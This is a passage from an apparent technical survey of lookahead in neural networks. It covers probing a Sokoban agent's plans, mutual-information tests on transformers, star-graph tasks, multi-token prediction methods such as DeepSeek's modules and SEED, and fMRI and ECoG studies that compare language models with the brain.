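In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that learned the game by trial and error, with no built-in model of the game to search. The agent is a recurrent network that runs its three layers three times before each move. Each layer holds a vector of 32 numbers for every square of the 8 × 8 board.

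The researchers trained linear probes to predict from a square's vector the direction in which the agent would next push a box off that square, if it ever did. Other probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square. Both did far better than linear probes on the raw board. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before acting, the decoded moves matched its later behaviour better, which suggests that it was still improving its plan.

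To test whether the agent uses these plans, the researchers designed levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" at the squares on the short route, and its vector for a direction of movement at the start of the long one. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the agent then solved the level by the long route.

| Layer | Agent's route | Agent's route, random directions | Box's route | Box's route, random directions |
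|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The results for random directions varied a lot between draws but were much lower on average. This is good evidence that the agent acts on the routes the probes decode. However, the researchers added the "never" direction at every step, so the agent didn't have to remember the new plan.

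Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, tested memory in a similar agent. They found that 59 of its 96 channels, each of which holds one number per square, represent future moves. When they erased what these channels had kept from the previous step and let the network recompute them from the current board, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Unlike Leela, this agent stores plans at one step and uses them at later ones.

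### Turning hidden states into codes

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues studied small transformers that write one token at a time, as language models do. They asked how much one can learn from the computation on a prefix about the states the model later uses to predict each token. As in their probing experiments, the states for one prefix contain too many numbers to use directly, so they compressed them first.

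Their compressor, a *vector-quantized variational autoencoder*, turns a block of states into a single vector $r$ and then replaces it with the nearest entry in a learned list $e_1, \ldots, e_K$:

$$Z = \arg\min_k \|r - e_k\|^2$$

A decoder tries to rebuild the original states from that entry, and training reduces its error. The number $Z$ is the block's code. In the tests of distance, each prefix received one of 256 codes, and each later final-layer state one of 64. The researchers counted how often each pair of codes occurred together and computed their mutual information:

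$$I(A;B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

The mutual information between the two codes is zero if they are independent, and grows as one reveals more about the other. Unlike a probe, neither compressor learns to predict later tokens, so neither can memorise which tokens follow which. In tests, the method correctly ranked artificial pairs with known mutual information.

The compression is severe, though, because a choice among 256 codes carries at most 8 bits. For short path-finding puzzles, the error in the rebuilt states was 75% as large as the states themselves. The researchers therefore compare only relative values within an experiment.

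A more serious problem is that the prefix states and the later states both depend on the same text. If the code for the prefix only records part of a puzzle, it will share information with the states that later produce the answer, even if the model hasn't started solving the puzzle. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues accept that mutual information doesn't measure planning directly.

### A short horizon in a grammar and a longer one in graphs

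The first task was to continue sentences from a *context-free grammar*, a set of rules that repeatedly replace one symbol with a short string of others until only words remain. The prefix codes shared the most information with the state that predicts the next token, and only about a fifth as much with the state at k=11. The larger model on which their probes had been inconclusive showed the same pattern.

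In the second task, the model received the connections of a graph in random order and had to write a path from node 1 to node 2, such as "1 17 13 2". Each graph had two correct paths and at least one decoy of the same length that ended elsewhere. The first token of the answer is always "1", so the first choice is at k=2. The model has to trace where the neighbours of node 1 lead to tell them apart.

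On short paths, the prefix codes shared more information with the state for the second intermediate node (k=3) than with the state for the first (k=2). The researchers suggest that the model works backwards from the goal, as a person might. On paths with four intermediate nodes, the shared information stayed fairly high throughout instead of falling steadily as it had in the grammar.

The researchers also trained versions of the models to predict several tokens from each position, up to k=4 for the grammar and k=2 for the graphs. In these versions, the shared information declined slightly more slowly in the grammar and was slightly more even across the nodes of long paths in the graphs. These differences were much smaller than those between the two tasks, and the researchers found no consistent effect of the training objective.

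### Keeping track of a second correct path

Because each graph has two correct paths, the researchers could also test whether a model represents the one it doesn't write. For the puzzles it solved, they divided the information that the prefix codes shared with the unused correct path by the information that the codes shared with a decoy. A ratio above 1 means that the codes reveal more about the unused correct path than about the decoy.

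| Task | Training | Ratio | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short paths | Next token | 7.60 | 92% |
| Short paths | Several tokens | 6.29 | 88% |
| Long paths | Next token | 1.45 | 60% |
| Long paths | Several tokens | 1.82 | 85% |

All four ratios are above 1, so the models seem to represent something about the unused path, but this doesn't necessarily mean that they compare alternatives. A model that searches backwards from node 2 would find both correct paths but not the decoy, which doesn't reach node 2. The ratio would then be high even if the model took the first path it completed.

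Some causal evidence comes from chess. Cruz selected puzzles in which Leela gave two first moves about equal probability. Patching the square of the third move in one line often made the first move of the other line more probable. One would expect this if the probabilities Leela gives the first moves depend on where both lines lead.

### When the next step depends on later ones

In chess puzzles, Sokoban and path finding, it is hard to choose a good next step without some information about later steps. In the grammar, as in most text, a model can usually predict the next token without working out later ones. This difference is the most likely reason the horizons differ, but the tasks also differ in their prompts, their answers and the uncertainty of their later tokens. A cleaner test would use the same graphs but accept any neighbour of node 1 as an answer, so that the model would not need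 to look further ahead.

The need can arise later than the next step, as the sine task showed. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) gives a general reason. Two prefixes may have the same probabilities for the next token but different ones for later tokens, and a recurrent network that predicts as well as possible has to represent them differently. The paper extends this to transformers only as a hypothesis, and a record of the past would be enough to distinguish the prefixes.

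Models don't always learn to look ahead when a task requires it. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) tested this with star graphs, in which several branches of equal length start from one node. Given the end of one branch, a model had to name that branch's first node without writing any intermediate steps. A small transformer learned to look up to three steps ahead, although earlier work had reported that next-token training fails completely on such graphs. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five steps, and GPT-5.4 (March 2026) reached seven with only examples in its prompt. These are the greatest depths at which the models beat chance, and the models may not have been reliable there.

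*Where's the Plan?* found no such lookahead in language models at k=8 in general text, although its probes were weak. *Unlocking the Future* (2024) tested language models on a planning task with explicit rules. When the models succeeded, probes could decode a few of their coming decisions from the middle and upper layers, less accurately at greater distances. Together with the results on graphs, this suggests that transformers can learn to look ahead when a task requires it. These results don't show how often transformers do so in ordinary writing. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues tested the horizon only on the grammar and the graphs.

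Unlike Leela, language models can also write down intermediate steps and read them back. Models that Xu, Jettkant and Ruis trained to write out the path needed only 20 training updates to solve star graphs that required 20 steps of lookahead.

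## Models trained to predict several tokens at once

Ordinary training scores each position only on predicting the next token, so any lookahead in a hidden state arises indirectly. *Multi-token prediction* also scores each position on tokens further ahead. Comparing the two kinds of model shows what changes when training rewards lookahead directly. Models trained on multi-token prediction hold more information about later tokens in their hidden states, but this may not be why they sometimes do better on benchmarks.

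### A shared trunk with several heads

Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2024), in *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction*, put $n$ output heads on a shared *trunk*, the stack of layers that computes the hidden states. Head $k$ predicts the token $k$ places ahead, and the loss adds up over the heads:

$$\mathcal{L}_n = -\sum_t \sum_{k=1}^{n} \log p_k(x_{t+k} \mid x_{\le t})$$

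With $n=1$, this is ordinary next-token training. At the token "in", one head has to predict "New" and another "York", and neither head receives the other's prediction. Training these heads also updates the trunk, unlike training Medusa heads on a frozen model. After training, users can discard all but the first head and generate text as usual, or keep the others to draft tokens. Models trained to predict four tokens generated text up to three times as fast.

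Gloeckle and colleagues also give an information-theoretic argument for the method. Let $X$ be the next token and $Y$ the one after it, given the text so far. Write $H$ for entropy and $I(X;Y)$ for the information the two tokens share. The lowest possible losses for one and two tokens are

$$H(X) = H(X \mid Y) + I(X;Y)$$
$$H(X) + H(Y) = H(X \mid Y) + 2\,I(X;Y) + H(Y \mid X)$$

The last term appears in the loss anyway at the next position. Apart from that term, the only change is that the shared information counts twice. Training therefore puts more weight on choices that affect later text, such as which city to name, than on choices that affect one word, such as the choice between "big" and "large". This follows from the loss alone, so it does not establish what a trained model represents.

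Their 13-billion-parameter model solved 12% more problems than a comparable next-token model on HumanEval and 17% more on MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks. According to the summary of these results in *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji, 2026), the method made small models worse at such tasks and began to help somewhere between 1 and 3 billion parameters. Predicting four tokens worked better for code than predicting eight.

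### A module that receives the token in between

The Chinese company DeepSeek used a different design for its model V3. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), an extra module combines the state at position $t$ with the embedding $e$ of the true next token. It passes the result through one transformer layer $F$, then applies the model's own output layer:

$$p(x_{t+2} \mid x_{\le t+1}) = \text{softmax}\Big(U\,F\big(M\,[h_t\,;\,e(x_{t+1})]\big)\Big)$$

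Here $M$ is a learned matrix and $U$ is the unembedding matrix. To predict "York", the module receives both the state at "in" and the word "New". Further modules can follow in a chain, each receiving one more true token. *Self-Distillation for Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) lists MiMo, GLM, LongCat and Qwen3-Next among the models that use this sequential design.

The extra input changes what the hidden state must contain. The lowest possible loss is now $H(X) + H(Y \mid X)$, which equals

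$$H(X \mid Y) + I(X;Y) + H(Y \mid X)$$

The shared information counts only once, so the argument for parallel heads no longer applies. The module can mostly infer "York" from "New", so the state at "in" doesn't have to make "York" predictable by itself. Training rewards information that becomes useful once the next token is known, such as the presence of an open bracket, in a form that one more layer can use. The sequential design rewards something close to pre-caching, while parallel heads reward states from which a decoder can read later tokens directly.

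According to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), the main model accepts the module's proposal for k=2 between 80% and 90% of the time, which makes generation 1.8 times as fast. The Medusa heads were right about 60% of the time at the same distance, but they predicted without seeing the token in between. As with the transplants in Future Lens, the module's higher figure therefore doesn't show that the state holds more information about the later token.

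### The shortcut in star graphs

Some of the interest in multi-token prediction comes from a puzzle that next-token training handles badly. The puzzle, from *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024), uses the star graphs introduced earlier. The model reads the edges in random order, then the start and the goal, and in this version has to write the whole path. If the arms are 7→3→9→4 and 7→5→2→8 and the goal is 4, the answer is "7 3 9 4", and the only hard step is choosing 3 over 5.

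During training the model receives the true earlier tokens, which is called *teacher forcing*. When it predicts 9, it can already see 3, so it only needs to find the edge that starts at 3. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. Once the model has learned to follow edges, the losses on 9 and 4 are close to zero and no longer help it learn. It must learn the whole search from the loss on 3 alone, which is much harder. When it generates its own answer, it picks an arm at random and follows it to the end.

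To test this explanation, they replaced the answer tokens in the input with copies of a dummy token, so that the model had to predict the whole path without seeing any of it. Some models then learned the task. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) notes that this method worked inconsistently, but still counts it as evidence that teacher forcing is the problem. The small transformer's success in the test by Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, where the first node was the whole answer and no easy tokens followed it, is also evidence for this.

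Zuhri and colleagues compared several kinds of training on this task. The table gives the percentage of test paths that were correct.

| Training | 3 arms, length 3 | 3 arms, length 5 | 5 arms, length 3 | 5 arms, length 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 33.8 | 32.5 | 19.5 | 0.1 |
| Parallel heads, 2 tokens | 100 | 59.0 | 19.6 | 0.1 |
| Parallel heads, 4 tokens | 100 | 100 | 100 | 19.5 |
| Sequential modules, 2 tokens | 100 | 32.5 | 100 | 19.2 |
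| Sequential modules, 4 tokens | 100 | 33.6 | 100 | 19.3 |

Most of the failures match random guessing, which gives 33% with three arms and 20% with five. Scores of 0.1% suggest that a model hadn't even learned to follow edges. With three long arms, four parallel heads succeeded, while sequential modules covering four tokens failed. This fits the difference between the designs, because a module that receives 3 can use the shortcut to predict 9. But the modules solved the graphs with five short arms, where two parallel heads failed, so the shortcut can't explain every result.

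### Learning to search backwards

In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026), Huang, Zhou and colleagues tested whether parallel heads help only by removing the shortcut. They replaced the star with a binary tree, in which every node on the path branches, so a model can't find the next node just by following an edge. Performance with next-token training now improved with more data and larger models, as the shortcut account predicts. Multi-token training still did better in most settings, so it must also help in another way.

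The advantage extended to two harder tasks. In Countdown, the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, and in 3-SAT it has to find true-or-false values that satisfy a set of logical clauses. All the models generated one token at a time with the first head.

| Tokens predicted in training | Countdown (%) | 3-SAT (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.3 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 60.4 | 28.2 |
| 3 | 63.2 | 69.5 |
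| 5 | 62.8 | 82.8 |
| 7 | 64.9 | 87.5 |

To find the cause, Huang and colleagues analysed a simplified two-layer transformer on star graphs with two arms of three nodes. In one of their examples, the edges are 3→7, 6→0, 7→2 and 3→6, and the prompt ends with the goal, 0, and the start, 3. The model has to write 6. It can do so by working backwards:

1. In the first layer, each position copies the token before it. The final 3 thereby receives the goal, 0, and the 0 in the edge 6→0 receives 6.
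2. In the second layer, the final position looks for 0 among the edges and reads the 6 stored there.

Both kinds of training could in principle produce this circuit, but only multi-token training does. The head for k=2 must predict the goal, which always comes directly before the final position. In the simplified model, this head reads the first layer's output, so its loss trains that layer to copy the previous token. With next-token training, the first layer's training signal must pass through an untrained second layer that attends equally to every position. The correct node never comes directly before the final position, so this signal pushes the first layer away from copying the previous token.

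Predicting the k=2 token helps in this example because it trains an attention pattern that next-token prediction needs. The token is already in the prompt, so predicting it adds no information about an unknown future to the state. The proof depends on simplifications, including a fixed order for the goal and the start, but an ordinary eight-layer transformer showed similar attention patterns on larger star graphs.

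Another mechanism applies when the graph is the same in every example and the model has to learn it from sample paths. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction*, analysed a model whose score for a next node $v$ is the sum of two learned weights:

$$s(v) = W^M_{u,v} + W^V_{g,v}$$

Here $u$ is the current node and $g$ the goal. $W^M$ records which nodes are neighbours, and $W^V$ which nodes lead to the goal. A *transfer layer* $W^T$ turns the scores for the next node into scores for the one after it:

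$$s_2(w) = \sum_v s(v)\,W^T_{v,w}$$

Training pushes $W^T$ towards a map of the edges. Suppose a sample path to $g$ runs from a through b to c, and the transfer layer has learned that d also leads to c. If the model gives c too low a probability, the k=2 loss raises the scores of both b and d for the goal $g$. Raising d's score is correct because d leads to $g$ through c, even if no sample path shows it. But the same loss also strengthens the step from a to d, which may not be an edge.

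On random graphs of 100 nodes, predicting two tokens with parallel heads raised accuracy from 30.8% to 36.1% on the goals that required the most combining of sample paths. It lowered accuracy from 92.6% to 92.0% on start and goal pairs whose connection appeared directly in the samples. Sequential modules, which receive the intermediate token, reached 31.9% and 93.7%. Zhong and colleagues' own variant also adds that token and reached 39.3% and 94.1%, so the sequential modules' lower score on the harder goals does not confirm that a module with the intermediate token rewards lookahead less.

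### Probes on matched models

These mechanisms concern small graphs. The most direct evidence from a language model comes from *SEED* (Lin, Pynadath and Zhang, 2026), which fine-tuned the same base model, Qwen3-1.7B, with and without an extra loss for later tokens, then trained the same probes on both versions.

SEED is a method of speculative decoding. It treats the first 26 of the model's 28 layers as an encoder and the last two as a drafter. The drafter works on the raw embeddings of the most recent tokens, and attends to keys and values that the full model has computed at earlier positions. If "in" is the last token that the full model has processed, the drafter has to predict "York" from the raw embedding of "New" and the information stored up to "in". Training combines this drafting loss with the ordinary one:

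$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{next}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{draft}}}{1+\lambda}$$

In the probing experiment, the drafter worked in blocks of four tokens, so the latest fully processed state was two to five places before the token being predicted. Two layers can do little with the raw embeddings, so the loss directly rewards the encoder for pre-caching whatever those layers will need.

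Lin and colleagues collected the states after layer 26 at 20,000 positions in solutions to GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. They trained five linear probes, one for each distance from k=1 to k=5. The probes predicted distant tokens more accurately from the SEED model's states than from the ordinary model's, in two runs with different seeds. They also tested probes on programming tasks and science questions.

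Because the two models share their starting weights and data, the difference must come from the extra loss. It is good evidence that rewarding preparation makes later tokens easier to decode, but there are three reasons for caution about what the probes found:

- The probes didn't receive the true next token, so the SEED states may only encode "New" more clearly.
- Each probe had few examples for its size, with 20,000 for about 311 million weights.
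- Layer 26 is where the drafter begins, and a comparison of layers found that SEED changed the states most around there. The ordinary model may hold some of the same information in other layers or in a less readable form.

The conditional probes described earlier would deal with the first problem, and probing every layer would help with the last.

Lin and colleagues attribute SEED's better task scores to this planning ahead. On GSM8K, though, the improvement was only from 56.3% to 57.1%, well within the margin of error for a test of about 1,300 problems. It was larger for code, at 66.5% to 68.8%, and for the 4-billion-parameter model on code, at 76.2% to 81.0%. The weight $\lambda$ also matters:

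| Weight of the drafting loss | GSM8K accuracy (%) | Average draft tokens accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 58.5 | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | 59.1 | 3.7 |
| 1.0 | 57.1 | 4.0 |
| 1.5 | 55.5 | 4.0 |
| 2.0 | 55.1 | 4.0 |

The differences are small, but accuracy appears to fall once the drafting loss outweighs the ordinary one, with no further benefit to the drafts.

Another of their experiments is evidence against the explanation that accuracy improved because the states held more information about future tokens. They gave the drafter its own copy of the last two layers instead of having it share weights with the main model. The drafting loss could still shape the encoder's states through the stored keys and values. If richer states were enough to improve accuracy, this version should have gained as well, but its GSM8K accuracy was 44.1%, compared with 57.5% with shared weights. Nobody probed its states,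 so they may have held less information about later tokens.

### States that share a future

In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) measured lookahead without training probes. They trained six-layer transformers to find routes through graphs by writing a series of moves, then compared pairs of final-layer states that had different next moves but the same move $k$ places ahead. If the states represent the later move, these pairs should be more similar than random pairs. The table shows the extra cosine similarity on random graphs.

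| Tokens predicted in training | k=2 | k=3 | k=4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.027 | 0.022 | 0.036 |
| 2 | 0.210 | 0.074 | 0.062 |
| 3 | 0.195 | 0.167 | 0.107 |
| 4 | 0.176 | 0.162 | 0.171 |

Next-token training produced almost no such similarity, even though the models learned the task to about 97% accuracy. With multi-token training, the similarity extended mainly to the trained distances. Requiring different next moves rules out the two-step route by which "New" leads to "York", and the SEED probes did not rule it out. The result also fits the small differences in mutual information that Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found, since their compression to a few bits may have missed such modest changes.

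However, the extra heads take these final-layer states as input, so minimizing the loss nearly requires this similarity. It doesn't show that the model uses the information to choose its next move. The information also made illegal moves more likely. As the number of predicted tokens rose from one to four, the total probability of legal next moves fell from 99.5% to 98.5%. At these rates, a model that samples its moves would make at least one illegal move in about 14% of ten-step routes, up from 5%. Some of the lost probability went to moves that would have brought the route closer to a shared later point if the edge had existed, which is the same error as the spurious step from a to d in the earlier analysis.

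A test on taxi routes in Manhattan suggests that training a model to predict later tokens can also improve its representation of the current state. A linear probe identified the taxi's current location correctly 92.6% of the time after next-token training and 96.4% after training to predict four tokens. The share of completed routes that were valid also rose slightly, from 99.3% to 99.7%. A model has to represent where the taxi is to predict several turns ahead, and that representation also helps it predict the next turn.

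### Adapting models trained for the next token

Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so engineers often add multi-token prediction to an existing one. Besides training a head for a frozen model, as described earlier, Mehra and colleagues trained the heads and the model together. This improved the predictions but didn't fully overcome the model's specialisation in predicting the next token.

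Samragh and colleagues, in *Your LLM Knows the Future*, append special mask tokens to the text and train small additions to the weights, active only at the masks, to predict the coming tokens there. A small separate network then picks each token, taking into account the one just chosen. In Lin and colleagues' reimplementation on GSM8K, the model accepted 69.8% of the tokens drafted four at a time, close to the 73.0% for SEED. *Efficient Training-Free Multi-Token Prediction via Embedding-Space Probing* also uses mask tokens but trains nothing. It arranges the guesses in a tree of possible continuations, which the frozen model then checks.

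These methods draft well without retraining the main weights, so the ability to predict several tokens must largely exist already. But each mask passes through the model's layers and can attend to the whole text. The model may compute "York" at the mask rather than read it from the state at "in", so the methods' accuracy may not measure what ordinary states contain. This extra computation may also explain why the methods avoid some of the limits of a small head on one state.

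### Three other ways to reward lookahead

Zuhri and colleagues argue that predicting exact later tokens is too hard to be a useful extra task. In a small model with 16 heads, the further ahead a head predicted, the higher its loss was and the more slowly it improved. Their alternative, *token order prediction*, trains one extra output layer to rank the vocabulary by how soon each token will appear. A token whose next appearance is $d$ places ahead, within a window of $W$ tokens, gets the score $W-d$, and tokens that don't appear in the window get no score. Training matches the softmax of the layer's outputs to the softmax of these scores.

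This formula makes a token's target weight proportional to $e^{-d}$. If the upcoming tokens are all different, the next one gets 63% of the weight, the second 23% and the third 9%. The first four together get 98%, however long the window is. Token order prediction is therefore mostly another form of next-token prediction, with modest weight on the few tokens after that. This would explain why window sizes from 4 to 4,096 gave broadly similar results. Token order prediction nevertheless reached 100% accuracy on all four star-graph settings in the earlier table.

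*Thinking into the Future* (Noci, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026) presents latent lookahead, a method that gives the model extra computation before it writes. The model feeds its final hidden state back in as if it were a token, repeats this several times, and learns to predict one of the coming tokens from each of these latent states. The latent states can all attend to one another, so what the model works out about a later token can change its prediction of the next one. In a Sudoku, for example, working out the second empty cell may settle the first.

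| Method | 4 × 4 Sudoku (%) | 9 × 9 Sudoku (%) | Graph questions (%) | Mazes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 78.0 | 12.5 | 80.5 | 18.5 |
| Same number of filler tokens | 86.0 | 12.5 | 82.5 | 19.5 |
| Latent lookahead | 93.5 | 35.5 | 91.8 | 21.5 |

On Sudoku, ordinary multi-token heads stopped improving as the number of predicted tokens grew, while latent lookahead kept improving. Much of latent lookahead's advantage must come from computation that an ordinary model doesn't do, so the result provides little evidence about ordinary hidden states. Adding latent lookahead to pretrained models with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters gave mixed results, and these models seemed to have trouble learning to look ahead.

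The *Belief State Transformer* uses one network that reads the beginning of a text forwards and another that reads its end backwards. It learns to use both states to predict the token just after the beginning and the token just before the end. The same forward state has to work with many possible endings, so it needs to contain what the beginning implies about all the later text. Like *Twin Networks*, it uses a backward reader during training, but it predicts tokens instead of matching states. It too can solve star graphs, and it can generate text without being given an ending.

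### Benchmark scores and predictions of later tokens

Zuhri and colleagues also trained language models of 340 million, 1.8 billion and 7 billion parameters on educational web text. The table compares their largest models on LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage), HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) and, after further training on mathematics, GSM8K. The last column shows how many tokens the model accepted per run, across four kinds of text, when its extra outputs served as drafters.

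| Training | LAMBADA (%) | HellaSwag (%) | GSM8K (%) | Tokens accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 55.9 | 67.4 | 53.5 | |
| Parallel heads | 53.1 | 65.9 | 50.8 | 2.1 to 2.5 |
| Sequential modules | 55.6 | 66.0 | 7.5 | 2.9 to 3.0 |
| Token order | 57.0 | 68.7 | 55.6 | 1.4 to 1.6 |

Multi-token training lowered accuracy on all three benchmarks, including LAMBADA, which measures next-word prediction quite directly. But the models also differed in depth. The researchers removed three layers from the trunk of each multi-token model so that its extra heads would not increase the number of parameters. The next-token prediction therefore passed through fewer layers, which could account for some or all of the loss. Token order prediction needs no extra transformer layers, so its model kept the full depth. The 7.5% for sequential modules probably reflects a problem with the further training,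 and Zuhri and colleagues suspect overfitting.

The effect of scale also differs between studies. On coding, Gloeckle and colleagues' method helped only larger models. In Zuhri and colleagues' general benchmarks, parallel heads were competitive at 340 million parameters and fell behind at 7 billion. Limited capacity can't explain a disadvantage that appears only in larger models, but it is a plausible cause of harm in small networks. In the 2025 path-planning study, two-token training reduced accuracy from 56.2% to 50.1% on graphs of 300 nodes when states had 120 numbers, but raised it from 55.9% to 57.5% when they had 320.

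Training time also complicates the comparison. Gloeckle and colleagues report that parallel heads don't increase it, but *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) points out that DeepSeek's sequential module does, and that DeepSeek's comparison doesn't account for the extra time. A next-token model given the same extra time might close some of the gap.

The last column of the table suggests that good benchmark scores don't require good predictions of exact later tokens. The token-order model had the best benchmark scores but was the worst at drafting, while the sequential model was the best at drafting but didn't improve on the benchmarks. The drafting figures are an imperfect measure of the hidden states, because sequential modules receive intermediate tokens and the token-order layer learns only a ranking. Even so, these figures, Huang and colleagues' circuit and SEED's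 failure with separate weights suggest that at least some of the gains come from a changed training signal. A more direct test would be to remove the information about later tokens from a trained model's states and measure whether its next-token predictions get worse.

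## Brain recordings and the prediction of several words

Some neuroscientists think that the human brain predicts several words ahead while listening, and that models trained only to predict the next token lack this ability. Their evidence comes from comparing language models' hidden states with brain recordings of people listening to stories. Newer studies suggest that these comparisons might give the same results even if the brain predicted nothing. The evidence that people plan later words when they speak is better, but speaking differs from listening in ways that matter for the comparison with language models.

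### Predicting brain signals from hidden states

An *encoding model* predicts brain activity from a description of what a person is hearing. Researchers run a language model on the transcript of a story and collect its hidden state at each word. They then fit a linear map $W$ from these states $X$ to the recorded signal $Y$, and test it on parts of the story that they left out of the fitting. The *brain score* is the correlation between the predicted and the actual signal:

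$$R(X) = \text{corr}(WX,\; Y)$$

Caucheteux, Gramfort and King (2023), in *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain*, applied this method to brain recordings of 304 people listening to short stories. The preprint, *Long-range and hierarchical language predictions in brains and algorithms* (2021), reports about 70 minutes of stories per listener, but the journal version reports an average of 26 minutes. They used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks slow changes in blood oxygen at thousands of small locations in the brain. The scanner took an image every 1.5 seconds. Because the blood response lags behind brain activity, the researchers predicted each image from the words of the preceding nine seconds.

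They mostly used the eighth layer of a 12-layer GPT-2. The highest brain score was 0.23, in a region of the temporal lobe that processes speech. This is about 60% of the highest score that the noise in the recordings allows. They estimated that limit by predicting each listener's signal from the other listeners' signals.

### The forecast score

The researchers then gave the encoding model some of the future. To GPT-2's state at the current word, they added its states at seven consecutive later words, the last of them $d$ words ahead. With $d=8$, this window $\tilde X^{(d)}$ covers k=2 to k=8, counted in words instead of tokens. The *forecast score* is the resulting gain:

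$$F^{d}(X) = R\big(X \oplus \tilde X^{(d)}\big) - R(X)$$

where $\oplus$ means that the encoding model receives both sets of states. The score was highest at $d=8$, or 3.15 seconds of speech, where the window raised the average brain score by 23%. Windows of random states didn't help.

The best distance was longer in the prefrontal cortex than in the temporal lobe, although the difference between two representative regions was only 0.9 words. The frontal and parietal regions also matched deeper layers of GPT-2. When the researchers separated the states into syntax and meaning, the score peaked at eight words for meaning and five for syntax. However, adding distant syntax made the predictions worse than adding nothing, so these data provide no evidence that the brain predicts syntax far ahead. Caucheteux and colleagues conclude that the brain makes predictions over several timescales, as *predictive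 coding* theory proposes. In this theory, the brain constantly predicts its input and learns from its errors.

Decoding later tokens from a language model means predicting "York" from the state at "in", whereas this encoding model receives the state that GPT-2 computed after reading "York". The gain shows that brain activity is related to the text that follows, which could happen simply because a story stays on the same subject for a while. The researchers also replaced the real words with continuations written by GPT-2 and got a similar but smaller gain. A listener who predicts likely words would produce this result, but it could also occur because GPT-2's continuations would stay on the subject.

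The slow blood response creates another problem. Suppose the encoding model relates an image to a word heard six seconds earlier. The word eight places later came about three seconds before the image, so the signal may already include the brain's response to it. The ordinary encoding model also includes that later word, at a shorter delay, but the extra states could still contain more detail about it.

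In the fine-tuning experiment, the encoding model received no future words. Caucheteux and colleagues trained GPT-2 further on Wikipedia, with half of the loss for predicting the next word and half for predicting the original GPT-2's eighth-layer state eight words later. In frontal and parietal language regions, this model's brain scores were on average more than 2% higher than those of a GPT-2 fine-tuned only to predict the next word. Auditory regions showed no significant gain. This experiment is the closest parallel to multi-token training, but its effect was far smaller than the 23% gain from giving the encoding model the real later words. The extra training may also have made GPT-2 represent the topic more strongly, since much of what can be predicted about a state eight words ahead is its topic.

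### Brain activity before a word begins

Electrodes on the brain's surface record activity on a scale of milliseconds, so researchers can separate activity before a word from the response to it. In *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022) used this technique, called electrocorticography (ECoG), to record nine epilepsy patients while they listened to a 30-minute podcast. For each electrode and each moment around the start of a word, the researchers fitted a linear map from the word's vector to the signal. They first used GloVe, which gives a word the same vector in every context.

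The maps predicted brain activity better than chance up to 800 milliseconds before the word began, or about two words at the podcast's average rate. With GPT-2's states in place of GloVe vectors, they did so up to four seconds before. But GPT-2's states contain information about earlier words, so the longer range would be expected even if the brain predicted nothing.

Because neighbouring words are related, Goldstein and colleagues tried several controls. They replaced the GloVe vectors with random ones, removed repeated word pairs, and compared the previous word's vector alone with the vectors of both words. The effect before the word remained each time. They also looked at words that GPT-2 predicted wrongly. Before such a word began, the vector of GPT-2's wrong guess matched the brain activity well, and after the word began, the activity reflected the word the patients heard.

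In a separate experiment, 50 people read the transcript and guessed every next word. On average, they were right 28% of the time, compared with 6% for always guessing "the". The share of people who guessed a word correctly correlated strongly with GPT-2's probability for it ($r = 0.79$). This shows that people can predict words much as GPT-2 does when asked, but it doesn't show that they do so while listening, which the brain recordings help to test.

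### Features that are useful for many tasks

Part of the case for prediction in the brain is that models that predict words better also tend to have higher brain scores. Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, argue that this correlation has a simpler cause. They compared 97 representations of language, taken from language models, translation models and grammatical taggers, using fMRI recordings of five people who had each heard about five hours of stories. Brain scores correlated with three other measures:

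| What the representation is good for | Correlation with brain score |
|---|---|
| Predicting the next word | 0.85 |
| Predicting the other representations | 0.86 |
| Predicting the states of an English-to-German translation model | 0.78 |

A plausible explanation for the last row is that some representations contain many kinds of linguistic information, which helps with all of these tasks and with predicting brain activity. The row is not good evidence that the brain understands English by translating it into German, especially as none of the listeners spoke fluent German.

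Antonello and Huth also compared GPT-2's layers. The last layer predicts the next word best, but brain scores peaked about 60% to 80% of the way through the network. In the 12-layer model, the ninth layer explained all of the brain signal that the last layer explained. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) reports a similar mismatch with fMRI and ECoG. In that study, richer layer features were associated with higher brain scores in every model, but the association between next-word prediction and brain scores varied between model families.

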